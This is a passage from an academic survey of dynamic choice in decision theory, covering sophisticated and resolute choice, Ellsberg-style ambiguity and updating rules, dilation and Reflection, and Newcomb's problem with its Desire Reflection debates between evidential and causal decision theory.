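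Buchak agrees with Briggs that it is irrational to choose a strategy dominated by an available one, and therefore that naive Rhoda is irrational. She denies only that sophisticated choice can be combined with the claim that the better strategy was available. Briggs answers that a strategy can be available even if it is not available at any single time. Buchak thinks that anyone who takes this seriously has no reason to treat their own future choices as fixed.

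To support the first half of this argument, Buchak replaces Rhoda with two people. Rhoda 1 decides whether to accept the bonus and the information. Rhoda 2, who will know whether the ticket is low, decides whether to gamble. As Buchak presents the payoffs, both would rather have Rhoda 1 listen and Rhoda 2 take the million than have Rhoda 1 refuse to listen. But if Rhoda 1 listens, Rhoda 2 will gamble, so Rhoda 1 refuses. The outcome is bad for both, yet most theorists would not call either irrational, since each does the best she can given what the other will do.

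This is Christensen's comparison with two people who share a bank account, applied to choices instead of beliefs, and it faces the same worry that it excuses too much. In an example adapted from Gustafsson, an academic prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000, and the assistant post to the full professorship. She has the contract for the full professorship. The dean will offer to exchange it for the associate post and, if she refuses, for the assistant post. She foresees that she would accept the second exchange, so the first offer would leave her choosing between the associate and assistant posts, and she would take the associate one. She therefore pays the dean $20 now to let her keep the contract she already has. By Buchak's reasoning, she never had the option of keeping it for free, and each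 of her momentary selves did the best it could.

Most philosophers think that such circular preferences are irrational. Buchak can agree, since one can object to a circle of preferences held at a single moment without mentioning any sequence of trades. But anyone who relies on the time-slice defence has to give up the money pump as an argument against such preferences, though many people find it convincing in simpler cases. The defence based on resolute choice avoids this consequence in Rhoda's problem, but it requires an answer to Gustafsson's objections. Buchak suggests that this defence may be the better option for those who think that the stages of one life have a unity that separate people lack.

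Someone who defends Rhoda as a sophisticated chooser accepts separability, which Machina and McClennen reject. This defender rejects Hammond's requirement that the structure of the tree should not matter, and also Briggs's claim about what was available.

### How people choose

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir tested the informal version of the sure-thing principle, the one about the businessman. In *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty* (1992), they asked students to imagine they had just taken a difficult exam and could buy a very cheap holiday in Hawaii. The offer would expire the next day, but they could pay a non-refundable 5 dollars to keep the right to buy at the same price the day after that. One group imagined they had passed, another that they had failed, and a third that they would not learn the result until the day after the offer expired.

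| Choice | Passed | Failed | Result not yet known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the holiday | 54% | 57% | 32% |
| Do not buy it | 16% | 12% | 7% |
| Pay $5 to decide later | 30% | 31% | 61% |

More than half of the students would buy the holiday if they had passed, and more than half would buy it if they had failed, but fewer than a third would buy it without knowing. These figures alone do not show that anyone violated the principle, because some students might go only to celebrate and others only to recover, and both would have a good reason to wait. Tversky and Shafir gave both the pass and the fail versions to a further group. About two thirds made the same choice in both, so the result would change the decision of at most a third, far fewer than the 61 percent who paid to wait for it.

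In another of their problems, students imagined that they had just played a game with equal chances of winning 200 dollars and losing 100, and could play it again. After a win, 69 percent would play again, and after a loss, 59 percent would, but only 36 percent would do so before knowing the result. Researchers later repeated both studies with 890 people online. They found a somewhat stronger holiday effect, with a Cramér's V (a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.30 compared with 0.22 in the original. The effect in the repeated game fell from 0.26 to 0.11, and the margin of error included zero.

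Tversky and Shafir explain the effect by the reasons students have for taking the holiday. A student who passes can treat it as a reward, and one who fails can treat it as a consolation. A student who doesn't know the result has neither reason yet, and does not work out that she will have one or the other. *The Disjunction Effect in Choice Under Uncertainty* also reports that people obeyed the principle once they became aware of what they would prefer given each outcome. This makes the effect a poor defence of Rhoda. The students paid for information that most of them could not use, and stopped when they noticed this, whereas Rhoda pays to avoid information even though she already knows what she would prefer given each outcome.

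In 1998 the economists Robin Cubitt, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden published a closer test of her situation, an experiment on which principle of staged choice people break. They used the *common ratio effect*, a relative of Allais's pattern. In Gustafsson's example of it, a person prefers a sure $1 million to a one-in-two chance of $3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. The second pair has the odds she would face if she first had a two-in-three chance of getting to choose from the first pair.

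Cubitt and his colleagues used much smaller prizes and gave different groups different versions of the problem. Some people chose between a sure prize and a gamble. Some made the same choice after surviving an earlier lottery. Some had to commit to a choice before that lottery, to take effect if they survived it. Others chose between single lotteries with the chances already multiplied together. If separability holds, people who have survived the lottery should choose like people who never faced one. If the timing of a decision doesn't matter, they should also choose like those who committed in advance.

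People who committed in advance were clearly more willing to gamble than people who chose after surviving the lottery. The survivors did not choose noticeably differently from people who had never faced a lottery, so they do not seem to have given weight to the risk they had borne, as Machina's account suggests they would. The results are less informative about resolute choice, because nobody asked the survivors to make a plan beforehand. Since the comparison was between groups, it also cannot show whether people would have foreseen their own change of preference or paid to prevent it.

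## Ellsberg's urn and a revealed colour: when the odds are unknown

Rhoda knows the chance of every prize and violates P2 because of how she weighs those chances. People also violate P2 when they don't know the chances, as Daniel Ellsberg argued in a 1961 article. In his example, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball at random. A bettor chooses whether to bet on "red" or "black" and, separately, whether to bet on "red or yellow" or "black or yellow". A winning bet is worth 1 unit of utility.

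| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Black | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Black or yellow | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Ellsberg predicted that many people would prefer "red" to "black" and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". The preferred bets have known chances of winning, 1/3 and 2/3. Experiments have generally confirmed his prediction for gains, though results for losses are more mixed. The two pairs differ only in what yellow pays, so P2 forbids this pattern of preferences. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) add that it conflicts with the idea that people's uncertain beliefs are probabilities at all. The first choice would require higher credence in red than black, and the second would require the reverse.

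Economists call this kind of uncertainty *ambiguity*. In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed the best-known theory of how people respond to it. They represent the bettor's opinion by a set C of probabilities and value each bet by its worst-case expected utility:

$$V(f) = \min_{P \in C} E_P[u(f)].$$

Here C contains every probability that gives red a chance of 1/3. "Black or yellow" is worth 2/3 because it wins on 60 of the 90 balls, however many of those are black. "Red or yellow" is worth only 1/3 because all 60 might be black. The horse-race bettor who ranked bets by their worst payoff used the same rule, but her set contained every possible probability.

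### What happens when someone reveals a colour

Suppose someone looks at the ball and tells the bettor whether it is yellow. The standard way to update a set of probabilities is to conditionalize each member separately. If the ball is yellow, both bets win. If it isn't, the chance that it is red is 30 divided by the total number of red and black balls, which could be anything from 1/3 to 1.

| What she knows | Worst case of "red or yellow" | Worst case of "black or yellow" |
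|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| The ball is yellow | 1 | 1 |
| The ball is not yellow | 1/3 | 0 |

Whatever she learns, she will think "red or yellow" at least as good as "black or yellow", but she now prefers "black or yellow". With a bonus of 0.1 added to "red or yellow", she will strictly prefer it after either message, but she still prefers "black or yellow" now, by 0.67 to 0.43.

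Like Rhoda, she has no single preference "given that the ball is not yellow". She favours red if yellow pays nothing and black if yellow wins. "Black or yellow" appeals to her because every ball missing from one colour is a ball of the other, so her chance of winning doesn't depend on the mix. Once she knows that the ball isn't yellow, her chance of winning with black does depend on it.

Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2020), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, use this example to model expert advice on climate policy. Each probability in the set is one expert's opinion. If the government prefers one policy to another only when every expert agrees, it never reverses itself, because the experts disagree about these two bets both before the message and after "not yellow". The reversal appears when the government settles disagreements by judging each policy on the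 opinion of the expert most pessimistic about it, so the set of probabilities does not cause the reversal by itself.

The reversal can cost the bettor money. *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) describes a naive bettor who can take "red or yellow" for free or pay a small fee to choose between the two bets after the message. She pays, intending to choose "black or yellow". If the ball isn't yellow, she changes her mind and chooses "red or yellow", and if it is yellow, both bets win. Whatever the colour, she gets what the free bet would have paid, minus the fee. A sophisticated bettor foresees this and would give up as much as a third of the prize to commit herself in advance or avoid hearing the message, whereas Rhoda would have given up less than a hundredth of her million.

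### Enlarging the set

Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proved in 2003 that a worst-case bettor who updates each member of her set is dynamically consistent if and only if the set is *rectangular* with respect to what she will learn. To check this, we take the chances of the possible messages E₁, …, Eₙ from one member of the set, P₀. For each message Eᵢ, we take the chances conditional on it from any member Pᵢ, which need not be the same one. We then combine them:

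$$Q(A) = \sum_i P_0(E_i)\,P_i(A \mid E_i).$$

The set is rectangular if it already contains every probability Q that we can make in this way.

The bettor's set of probabilities is not rectangular. If all 60 non-red balls are yellow, the chance of "not yellow" is 1/3. If all 60 are black, the chance of red given "not yellow" is also 1/3. Multiplying the two gives red a chance of 1/9, as if the urn contained only 10 red balls. Taking the chance of "not yellow" from the case with no yellow balls and the chance of red given "not yellow" from the case with no black balls makes red certain, because both chances are 1.

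We can make the set rectangular by adding all such combinations. The worst case of "black or yellow" is then 0, because red might be certain, while "red or yellow" is still worth 1/3. The bettor therefore prefers "red or yellow" from the beginning and never changes her mind, but this reverses the preference the theory was meant to explain. She also now values "red" at 1/9 and "black or yellow" at 0, so she would rather bet on the 30 red balls than on the 60 others, even though she knows both numbers and the message won't change them.

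Bastianello and colleagues accept this result and say it reflects the extra ambiguity the message creates. They derive the enlarged set by requiring the government to keep all its original experts and add as many new ones as it can without widening the range of opinions about how likely each message is or what to believe after it. But the number of red balls is the one thing the bettor knows for certain about the urn, and it seems perverse to ignore it in order to be consistent. Paolo Ghirardato, Fabio Maccheroni and Massimo Marinacci, whom Bastianello and colleagues quote, think dynamic consistency is compelling only for comparisons that ambiguity doesn't affect.

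The enlargement also depends on the message. Suppose someone will tell the bettor whether the ball is *red*. Every member of her original set gives red a chance of 1/3, and the set allows every division of the other 60 balls, so it is already rectangular and needs no enlargement. "Black or yellow" is worth 2/3 to her if she expects to learn whether the ball is red, but 0 if she expects to learn whether it is yellow.

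One could instead apply the theory only when the original set is rectangular. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that learning whether a ball is yellow is not unusual, and that a theory of rational choice should cover whatever information a person gets.

### Changing the updating rule

Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff keep the original set of probabilities and plan but change how the bettor updates. When she learns that the ball isn't yellow, she discards the probabilities that would make her abandon her plan and conditionalizes the rest.

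If she planned to bet on "black or yellow", she has to discard every probability that corresponds to fewer than 15 black balls. Once yellow is ruled out, the chance of black is 15/45 = 1/3 if there are 15 black balls, and the chance of red is 30/90 = 1/3 if there are 60. Both bets now have a worst case of 1/3, so she is willing to keep to her plan, and with a slightly higher cutoff she would prefer to keep to it. If yellow had paid nothing, she would have planned to bet on red and had no reason to discard anything. Her opinion about the number of black balls therefore depends on what she would have won if the ball had been yellow, although she knows that it isn't.

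Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that this makes her fall for sunk costs. Suppose the prize is 10 dollars and her utility is linear in money. Before the draw, she can pay a fee so that yellow wins as well. If she then learns that the ball isn't yellow, she bets on red or black. If the fee is 3 dollars, paying it and planning to bet on black has a worst-case expected value of 6.67 − 3 = 3.67 dollars, compared with 3.33 for keeping the money and planning to bet on red. So she pays, and she bets on black if the ball isn't yellow. If the fee is 4 dollars, she doesn't pay, and she bets on red. In both cases, she picks a colour with the same urn, the same information and the same 10 dollars at stake. The only differences are the fee she has already paid and the insurance she no longer needs.

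Siniscalchi replies in *Two out of three ain't bad* that Hanany and Klibanoff designed their rule to make later preferences depend on earlier plans, so pointing out this dependence is no criticism. He shares some of the misgivings about the rule but thinks his opponents are expressing their own taste when they call it irrational. His reply shows that the rule is coherent, but it doesn't explain why a bettor who thought before the draw that the urn might contain 10 black balls should rule that number out afterwards to protect her plan. She could instead stick to her plan without changing her opinion, as McClennen's resolute chooser does, which would at least be more candid.

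People who maximize expected utility with a single probability don't need such a rule, because conditionalizing already keeps them to their plans. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) restates the converse, that any such person who is dynamically consistent can be represented as conditionalizing, given some view of how her signals are generated. For example, someone who seems to overreact to a medical test may always have thought it more accurate than its manufacturer claims.

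Statisticians face the bettor's problem when they choose procedures by their worst-case performance. A regulator might announce such a rule for approving drugs and then want to reject a drug that passes. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, look for an opinion that would justify keeping to the rule after seeing the data. They imagine a game against an opponent who chooses the probabilities so that even the best plan does as badly as possible. When the game has an equilibrium, a person who started with the opponent's probabilities and conditionalized on the data would want to carry out the plan chosen for its worst-case performance. The regulator can then ask whether those probabilities are believable.

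They correspond to at least 30 black balls in the urn. If the bettor believed there were that many, she would be happy to bet on black after learning that the ball isn't yellow. But she has no evidence for this, and the opponent's choice depends on which bets are on offer as well as on what the urn might contain.

### Accepting the reversal

According to Siniscalchi, a theory can do only two of three things: allow every attitude to ambiguity, have people choose only by what may still happen, and make them dynamically consistent. Epstein and Schneider restrict the attitudes, and Hanany and Klibanoff let choices depend on possibilities that have been ruled out. Siniscalchi gives up dynamic consistency and recommends sophisticated choice. His bettor knows that she will bet on red if she hears that the ball isn't yellow, so she doesn't count "black or yellow" among her options unless she can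 commit to it.

She may therefore pay to remain ignorant. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think her reason is quite different from Ulysses' reason for having himself tied to the mast. Ulysses can't argue himself out of his desire for the sirens, just as a smoker can't argue away a craving. But the bettor's set of probabilities is a model she made to help her think about the urn, and she can change it if it leads her to protect herself from her own future reasoning.

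Siniscalchi replies that the message is valuable to the bettor even under ambiguity. She refuses it only because staying ignorant also works as a commitment, which is worth more to her. Both sides accept a test of rationality that Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed, under which a choice is rational if the person would not regret it after someone had explained the analysis to her. Siniscalchi points out that the bettor, not her critics, must apply this test. If she understands both of her preferences and still endorses them, the conflict between them is not enough reason to criticize how she manages it.

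However, Siniscalchi also requires preferences to be transitive and never to lead to dominated choices, whether or not the person minds, so he needs to explain why dynamic consistency is different. He can say that his bettor, unlike the naive one, never knowingly takes a worse bet than one she could have had. But if she pays 0.2 to commit to "black or yellow", Briggs's objection to Rhoda applies to her too, because she could have kept the 0.2, waited for the message and bet on black.

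Lim and Park have the bettor take the expected reversal into account from the start. She needs credences about what she will be told, but she can use the worst case afterwards. She values each plan by averaging those later worst cases, weighted by her credences. This is meant for people like an economist who can't assign probabilities to every way a cash-transfer programme might work but has a good idea of what studies of such programmes tend to find. If the bettor's credence in yellow is 1/3, "red or yellow" is worth 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/3 = 5/9 and "black or yellow" is worth 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0 = 1/3. She no longer wants to commit herself, because she now prefers "red or yellow" from the start, but she has again lost her original preference.

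Al-Najjar and Weinstein would give up that preference openly. They think people choose as Ellsberg predicted out of a habit that serves them well elsewhere. Someone who offers you a bet on black may know how many black balls there are, or may have filled the urn himself, so suspicion is sensible. In an experiment where nobody can manipulate the odds, the same suspicion is a mistake. A bettor who accepts this could adopt a credence of 1/3 in each colour and be indifferent within both pairs. She would then treat a guess based on symmetry exactly like a count of the balls, which is why many people object to using a single probability. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *Rejoinder*, concede that the founders of the ambiguity literature found a real weakness in the Bayesian method, which has no account of what makes beliefs reasonable.

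### Dilation and Reflection

A set of probabilities can also become less precise whatever the evidence turns out to be, which is called dilation. Suppose a second urn contains only black and yellow balls, in an unknown proportion. Out of the bettor's sight, someone tosses a fair coin and draws a ball from this urn. He then tells her whether the results "match", meaning heads with black or tails with yellow.

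Let b be the proportion of black balls. Before the message, her credence in heads is exactly 1/2. The chance of a match is b/2 + (1 − b)/2 = 1/2 whatever b is. Conditionalization gives

$$P(\text{heads} \mid \text{match}) = \frac{b/2}{1/2} = b, \qquad P(\text{heads} \mid \text{no match}) = 1 - b.$$

Since b could be anything from 0 to 1, her credence in heads spreads from 1/2 to the whole interval after either message.

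If she values bets by their worst case, a bookmaker can profit at her expense. He sells her a ticket for 50 cents that pays 1 dollar on heads. After the message its worst-case value is 0, so she sells it back for 1 cent and loses 49 cents for certain. If she foresees his second offer, she will refuse the ticket even at 40 cents.

But it is hard to say what else she should believe. After "match", she knows that the coin landed heads if and only if the ball is black, so she must have the same opinion about both. She could avoid dilation by becoming exactly 50 percent confident of black, but a match was equally likely whether the ball was black or yellow, so the message gives her no reason to change her opinion about the ball. It does bear on the coin, because the chance of a match given heads is b, which she doesn't know, so she is now as uncertain about heads as she was about black.

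Whether dilation violates Reflection depends on how we extend the principle to sets of probabilities. If each probability in the set has to satisfy it separately, there is no violation, because the average of b and 1 − b is 1/2 for every b. Van Fraassen's span form, which he intended to cover vague opinions, also permits dilation, since 1/2 lies between 0 and 1. But dilation does violate Reflection if we treat the later set as a whole, the way the conditional form treats a later credence. The bettor is certain that her opinion about heads will be the interval from 0 to 1, so this version requires it to be that interval now. She would have to let a message she hasn't yet heard override the fact that the coin is fair.

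The first reading seems best for opinions, but it doesn't protect her from the bookmaker. Her prices violate even the span form, since she would pay 50 cents for the ticket now and knows she will pay nothing for it later. In Ellsberg's urn, each bet's value does stay within the range of its possible later values, and only the comparison between the bets reverses. Reflection about a margin no longer guarantees consistent preferences, because the two bets have their worst cases at different probabilities.

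Lim (2026), in *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, proposes a set-valued version of the expectation form, which he calls *Aumann plausibility*. It applies when every member of the set assigns the same probability to each message. We choose one probability from each possible later set and average them, weighting each by the chance of its message. The averages from all such choices should together form the original set. The coin fails this test because we can choose 1 after both messages, or 0 after both, so the average credence in heads can be anything from 0 to 1.

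In Lim's example, a government is considering a policy. A study will reveal whether the policy's effect elsewhere was −2 or +2, which are equally likely, and the local effect is within 1 of that figure. Every probability in the government's set makes the expected local effect 0. After a result of −2, the worst case is −3, and after +2 it is +1. These worst cases average −1, although the policy is worth 0 beforehand. The gap is smaller if the study is less accurate, and disappears if the study is useless.

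Lim proves that, under some technical conditions, a set passes his test only if its members agree on the chances of everything the data could distinguish and the set includes every combination of their opinions about the remaining questions. Ellsberg's set meets both requirements if the bettor will learn whether the ball is red. In the policy example, the average effect must be 0, so the government can believe in effects of −3 and +3, or of −1 and +1, but not in the combination of −3 and +1.

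He concludes that people should apply the worst-case rule after seeing the data only when their set passes the test. Otherwise, his benchmark is to choose a complete plan before seeing the data, comparing plans by their worst cases. Under this benchmark, the bettor with the coin ticket would plan to keep it whatever she hears, but she will want to sell it for a cent as soon as she hears anything.

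## Newcomb's boxes opened early: when your choice is evidence about what is already fixed

Rhoda and the bettor at Ellsberg's urn both depart from ordinary expected utility theory. But someone who conditionalizes and maximizes expected utility with a single set of credences can also foresee that she will reverse her preference. This can happen if she follows EDT and her choice is evidence about something it cannot influence.

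The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. *No Regrets* (Arntzenius 2007) uses a version with small sums. Mary can take box A alone or both A and B. Box B contains $1. A predictor has already put $10 in box A if he predicted that she would take only that box, and nothing if he predicted that she would take both. He is 90 percent reliable, whichever she chooses. Her utility is linear in dollars.

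| Mary's choice | Box A contains $10 | Box A is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Only A | $10 | 0 |
| Both | $11 | $1 |

EDT weights each outcome O by its probability given the act f:

$$EU(f) = \sum_O Cr(O \mid f)\,U(O).$$

Taking only A is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, and taking both is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11 = 2. A follower of EDT therefore takes only A.

In David Lewis's formulation of CDT, the agent first lists the causal situations K she might be in. Each one specifies how the outcome depends causally on what she does. She works out the expected utility of an act in each situation and averages the results, using her present credences in the situations:

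$$CU(f) = \sum_K Cr(K) \sum_O Cr(O \mid f \text{ and } K)\,U(O).$$

Mary's box A either contains $10 or is empty, and these are her two causal situations. If her credence that it contains $10 is p, taking only A is worth 10p and taking both boxes is worth 10p + 1. A follower of CDT therefore takes both, whatever p is.

Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, trace the disagreement between EDT and CDT to factors that the act cannot influence. EDT uses the probability of these factors given the act, and CDT uses their unconditional probability. Both theories use probabilities given the act for factors that the act does influence.

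### Desire Reflection

Arntzenius now adds a delay. Mary types her choice into a computer, and an hour later the game-master reads it and gives her the money. During that hour, she sees what is in the boxes, but she isn't completely sure what she typed. If box A is empty, EDT assigns a value of 0 to having typed "only A" and 1 to having typed "both". If it contains $10, the values are 10 and 11. So she knows before she chooses that she will later hope she took both, even though she now prefers taking only A.

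The reversal can happen without a faulty memory. In another version, Mary shares a bank account with Rosie, who makes the choice, and Mary never knows what Rosie chose. Mary at first hopes that Rosie took only A, but after seeing what is in the boxes, she hopes that Rosie took both.

Arntzenius objects that these preferences violate *Desire Reflection*, a counterpart of the expectation form of Reflection. If Des₀ and Des₁ are the desirability of an option now and later,

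$$Des_0(X) = E_0\big(Des_1(X)\big).$$

The principle allows changes of taste. You can prefer bananas today and know that you will prefer oranges tomorrow. But the principle forbids preferring a banana *for tomorrow's lunch* if you know that tomorrow morning you will prefer an orange for that same lunch. A money pump can exploit someone who violates this rule. Arntzenius concedes that she might anticipate the pump and keep her money, but he still finds the foreseeable change in her preferences worrying.

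His argument requires only *Weak Desire Reflection*, the principle that conditionalizing on evidence must not by itself produce a violation. He supports it by imagining a friend who shares your utilities and starting credences but has more information. The friend can't pass on the information, only advise you what to do. Surely you should follow the advice. Your better-informed later self is in the same position as this friend.

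### Why EDT fails and CDT passes

Suppose Mary thinks she is as likely to take only box A as to take both boxes. Her credence that box A contains $10 is then 0.5.

| | Value now under EDT | Expected value after seeing the contents |
|---|---|---|
| Only A | 9 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 |
| Both | 2 | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × 1 = 6 |

Her unconditional credence that the box contains $10 will go to 1 or 0, and it averages 0.5, as Reflection requires. But EDT uses her credence *given that she takes both*, which is 0.1 now. That credence will also go to 1 or 0 once she sees the contents, so its expected later value is 0.5. In general, if she will learn one of the propositions I₁, …, Iₙ,

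$$Cr(O \mid f) = \sum_k Cr(I_k \mid f)\,Cr(O \mid f \text{ and } I_k),$$

whereas the expected later value of Cr(O | f) weights the same terms by Cr(Iₖ). The two sums are sure to agree if the act is no evidence about what she will learn. Mary's act is strong evidence about what she will see.

Arntzenius's proof that CDT passes assumes that causal situations are fine-grained enough for an act and a situation together to determine the outcome. New information can then change the agent's credences in the situations, but not the value of an act in a given situation. By Reflection, her expected later credence in each situation equals her present credence, so the expected later value of each act equals its present value.

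If the world is indeterministic, an act and a situation may determine only the chances of the outcomes. Arntzenius then assumes that the agent knows those chances and sets her credences to match them, and that no other fact about the world before the act would change those credences. The proof still works for anything she could learn before she acts, but it could fail for later news, such as the result of a chancy process that her act set off.

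CDT can lose this advantage if she describes the situations too coarsely. In the extreme case, she recognizes only one situation, which covers every possibility, and CDT's formula becomes EDT's.

However, the proof doesn't require the situations to be causal. Schwarz points out in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* (2021) that one can also divide Newcomb's problem into the states "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong", each of which also determines the outcome of each act. If Mary averages over these states with fixed payoffs, she gets 9 for taking only A and 2 for taking both boxes, as under EDT, and by the same proof she satisfies Weak Desire Reflection. But if she began with equal credence in her two choices, then after seeing that box A is empty she is still 90 percent confident that the prediction was right. She therefore still values taking only A at 9, although she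 can see that it would get her nothing. So a theory can satisfy the principle and still give terrible advice. Arntzenius's argument may count against EDT, but it doesn't show that CDT is correct.

### The lottery buyer

In *Desire Reflection* (2008), Schwarz argues that a sensible person can violate the principle. A lottery ticket costs $1 and has a 50 percent chance of winning $1,000. Because of an administrative error, someone without a ticket also has a 1 in 10,000 chance of winning. Mary buys a ticket, forgets whether she did, and then learns whether she has won.

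| | She has won | She has not won |
|---|---|---|
| Bought a ticket | $999 | −$1 |
| Did not buy | $1,000 | 0 |

Whatever she learns, she will hope she didn't buy a ticket, because then she would be a dollar richer. She knew this in advance and was still right to buy one. Schwarz concludes that we should reject the expectation form of Desire Reflection.

He accepts a conditional form, modelled on van Fraassen's original principle:

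$$Des_0(X \mid Des_1(X) = x) = x.$$

The desirability of X given some supposition is the desirability of X and the supposition together. If Mary supposes that she will later value not buying at $1,000, she is supposing that she wins. Winning without buying is worth $1,000 to her now, so she satisfies the principle. She also satisfies it in Newcomb's problem, because taking both boxes is already worth $11 to her on the supposition that A contains $10. For beliefs, the expectation form follows from the conditional form by averaging, but this doesn't work for desirabilities because the weights depend on which act one is considering.

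The lottery seems to refute Desire Reflection as a requirement on how good a piece of news would be, but a defender of Arntzenius can deny that the buyer will *regret* buying. Suppose her causal situations specify whether she would win with a ticket and whether she would win without one, and she is almost certain that she bought one. If she wins, she learns that a ticket would win, but almost nothing about whether she would have won without one. By CDT's standard, buying is then worth $999 and not buying is worth about 10 cents. If she loses, buying is worth −$1. Beforehand, buying was worth $499, the average of $999 and −$1. So she regrets her purchase only if she loses, and her causal values satisfy Desire Reflection.

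In *Regrets?* (2009), the philosopher Robert Williams describes a similar gap between hope and the desires that guide action. Suppose you faced Newcomb's problem yesterday and can't remember what you did. If all you care about is money, you hope that you took one box. At breakfast someone will tell you what the boxes contained, and you will then hope that you took both. Williams thinks nothing is wrong with hoping this way. Defenders of Reflection don't think any kind of belief may violate it, so he asks why the desires that guide action must obey Desire Reflection when hope need not.

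Arntzenius's friend doesn't answer this question. If the friend could foresee whether you would win the lottery and advised you by news value, she would tell you not to buy a ticket, whatever she foresaw. You should ignore her, because buying a ticket affects the result she foresees. A friend who has looked in Mary's boxes will always tell her to take both, and a causalist thinks this friend is worth listening to because Mary's choice can't change what she saw. An evidentialist replies that if Mary takes the advice, the friend probably saw an empty box.

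So Schwarz's example defeats Arntzenius's argument if the argument assumes that violating Desire Reflection is enough to refute EDT. It doesn't show that the reversal in Newcomb's problem is as harmless as the one in the lottery. One could restrict the principle to information about things the act does not influence, so that it no longer applies to the lottery but still applies to Newcomb's problem. But an evidentialist has little reason to accept that restriction unless she already thinks causal influence is what matters.

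### Paying not to look

Mary's reversal has cost her nothing so far, because she sees the contents only after she chooses. Now suppose she can look before choosing, and the predictor's forecast of her final choice is still 90 percent reliable. If she follows EDT, she knows she will take both boxes after looking, whatever she sees. The predictor has probably foreseen this, so looking has an expected value of 0.9 × $1 + 0.1 × $11 = $2. If she doesn't look, she will take only A, which has an expected value of $9. She would therefore pay up to $7 not to look.

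Using the traditional amounts, $1,000 in one box and $1 million or nothing in the other, Wells calculates in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* that an evidentialist would pay up to $799,000 to avoid a free look.

A causalist finds this absurd. Suppose Mary pays $6 and takes only A. She ends up with $4 if the box is full and loses $6 if it is empty. By looking and taking both, she could have had $11 or $1 instead, so she is $7 worse off in either case. Good's theorem doesn't apply here, because it assumes that her acts are not evidence about the relevant facts.

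The evidentialist replies that people who pay do better. With a fee of $6, they average $3, while people who look and take both average $2. Wells accepts the figures but not the conclusion. He imagines an observer who puts money in a box for anyone with blue eyes. If blue-eyed people happened to leave a second box behind and green-eyed people didn't, the blue-eyed people would be richer, but only because the observer gave them better opportunities. Similarly, the predictor mostly gives the $10 to people who will take one box. Schwarz also thinks such comparisons count only when everyone faces the same choice. A person who looks, sees $10 in box A and still leaves the dollar in box B does best of all, averaging $9 with no fee, yet causalists and evidentialists agree that her final choice is foolish.

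Isaacs and Levinstein also criticize EDT, but they interpret the payment more charitably. Lewis had charged that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational", meaning that its followers try to manage the news instead of the world. But on Isaacs and Levinstein's reading, Mary is a sophisticated chooser, like Ulysses at the mast. She pays to stop herself from making a later choice that she now opposes. She would rather commit herself to taking only A, but she doesn't have that option.

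Isaacs and Levinstein think another case fits Lewis's charge better. Captors toss a coin and will torture John if it lands tails. In each of two rounds they show him a light, which is red with probability 0.9 if the coin landed tails and 0.1 if it landed heads, and otherwise green. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to make sure that any later light is red too. The captors erase his memory between rounds, and he is certain that he will make the same choice each time he sees red. Suppose he now sees red. If he doesn't pay, his credence that they will torture him is 0.9. If he pays, he may be in the second round after a green light in the first, in which case the two lights cancel out and his credence should be 0.5. His overall credence is then between 0.5 and 0.9. A follower of EDT pays for this better news, although paying doesn't affect the coin or protect him from any later choice. Isaacs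 and Levinstein acknowledge that the calculation depends on how one responds to losing track of time. Under a halfer rule like the one Briggs formulated for Sleeping Beauty, paying doesn't improve the news.

Wells describes a case in which following EDT loses money on average, although everyone has the same opportunities. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 check or a $4,000 invoice. The agent must either take the box for free or buy it for $3,000, and the contents are the same either way. Taking it for free is worth $1,000 on average. After the toss, a predictor guesses whether she will buy the box. He turns a light on if the box contains the check and he predicts that she will take it for free, and off if it contains the invoice and he predicts that she will buy it. Otherwise, he tosses another coin to decide. She can look at the light or pay $2,000 to choose without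 looking.

If the predictor never makes a mistake, EDT assigns these values after she looks.

| Light | Buy for $3,000 | Take for free |
|---|---|---|
| On | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| Off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

When the light is on, for example, buying the box would show that the predictor foresaw the purchase, which is possible only if the box contains the check. Taking the box for free would leave a one-third chance that it contains the invoice. So a follower of EDT buys the box whether the light is on or off, and loses $2,000 on average. To prevent this, she pays the $2,000 fee and takes the box for free, losing $1,000 on average. A follower of CDT looks, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average.

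The evidentialist can't defend this payment by pointing to her wealth. She could say that she made the best choice at each stage, given what she would do later, as Buchak says of the sophisticated Rhoda. But she would then have to give up the appeal to average returns, which was her main argument for taking one box.

Followers of CDT can also have reason to avoid information. In another of Schwarz's examples, you can check whether it is raining before choosing between a black box and a white one. If a reliable predictor foresaw that you would check, she put $1 in the black box and nothing in the white. Otherwise she put $2 in the white box and nothing in the black. You think each prediction equally likely. If you check, you will become confident that she foresaw it and will choose the black box. If you don't check, you will choose the white box. By your present credences, the black box is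 worth 50 cents and the white box $1, so if you follow CDT, you would pay up to 50 cents not to find out about the weather. The act of checking changes your opinion about the boxes, whatever the weather turns out to be. *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024) argues more generally that, under the assumptions behind recent charges of dynamic inconsistency against EDT and CDT, any theory that satisfies two attractive postulates has similar trouble.

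### The independence that the sure-thing principle needs

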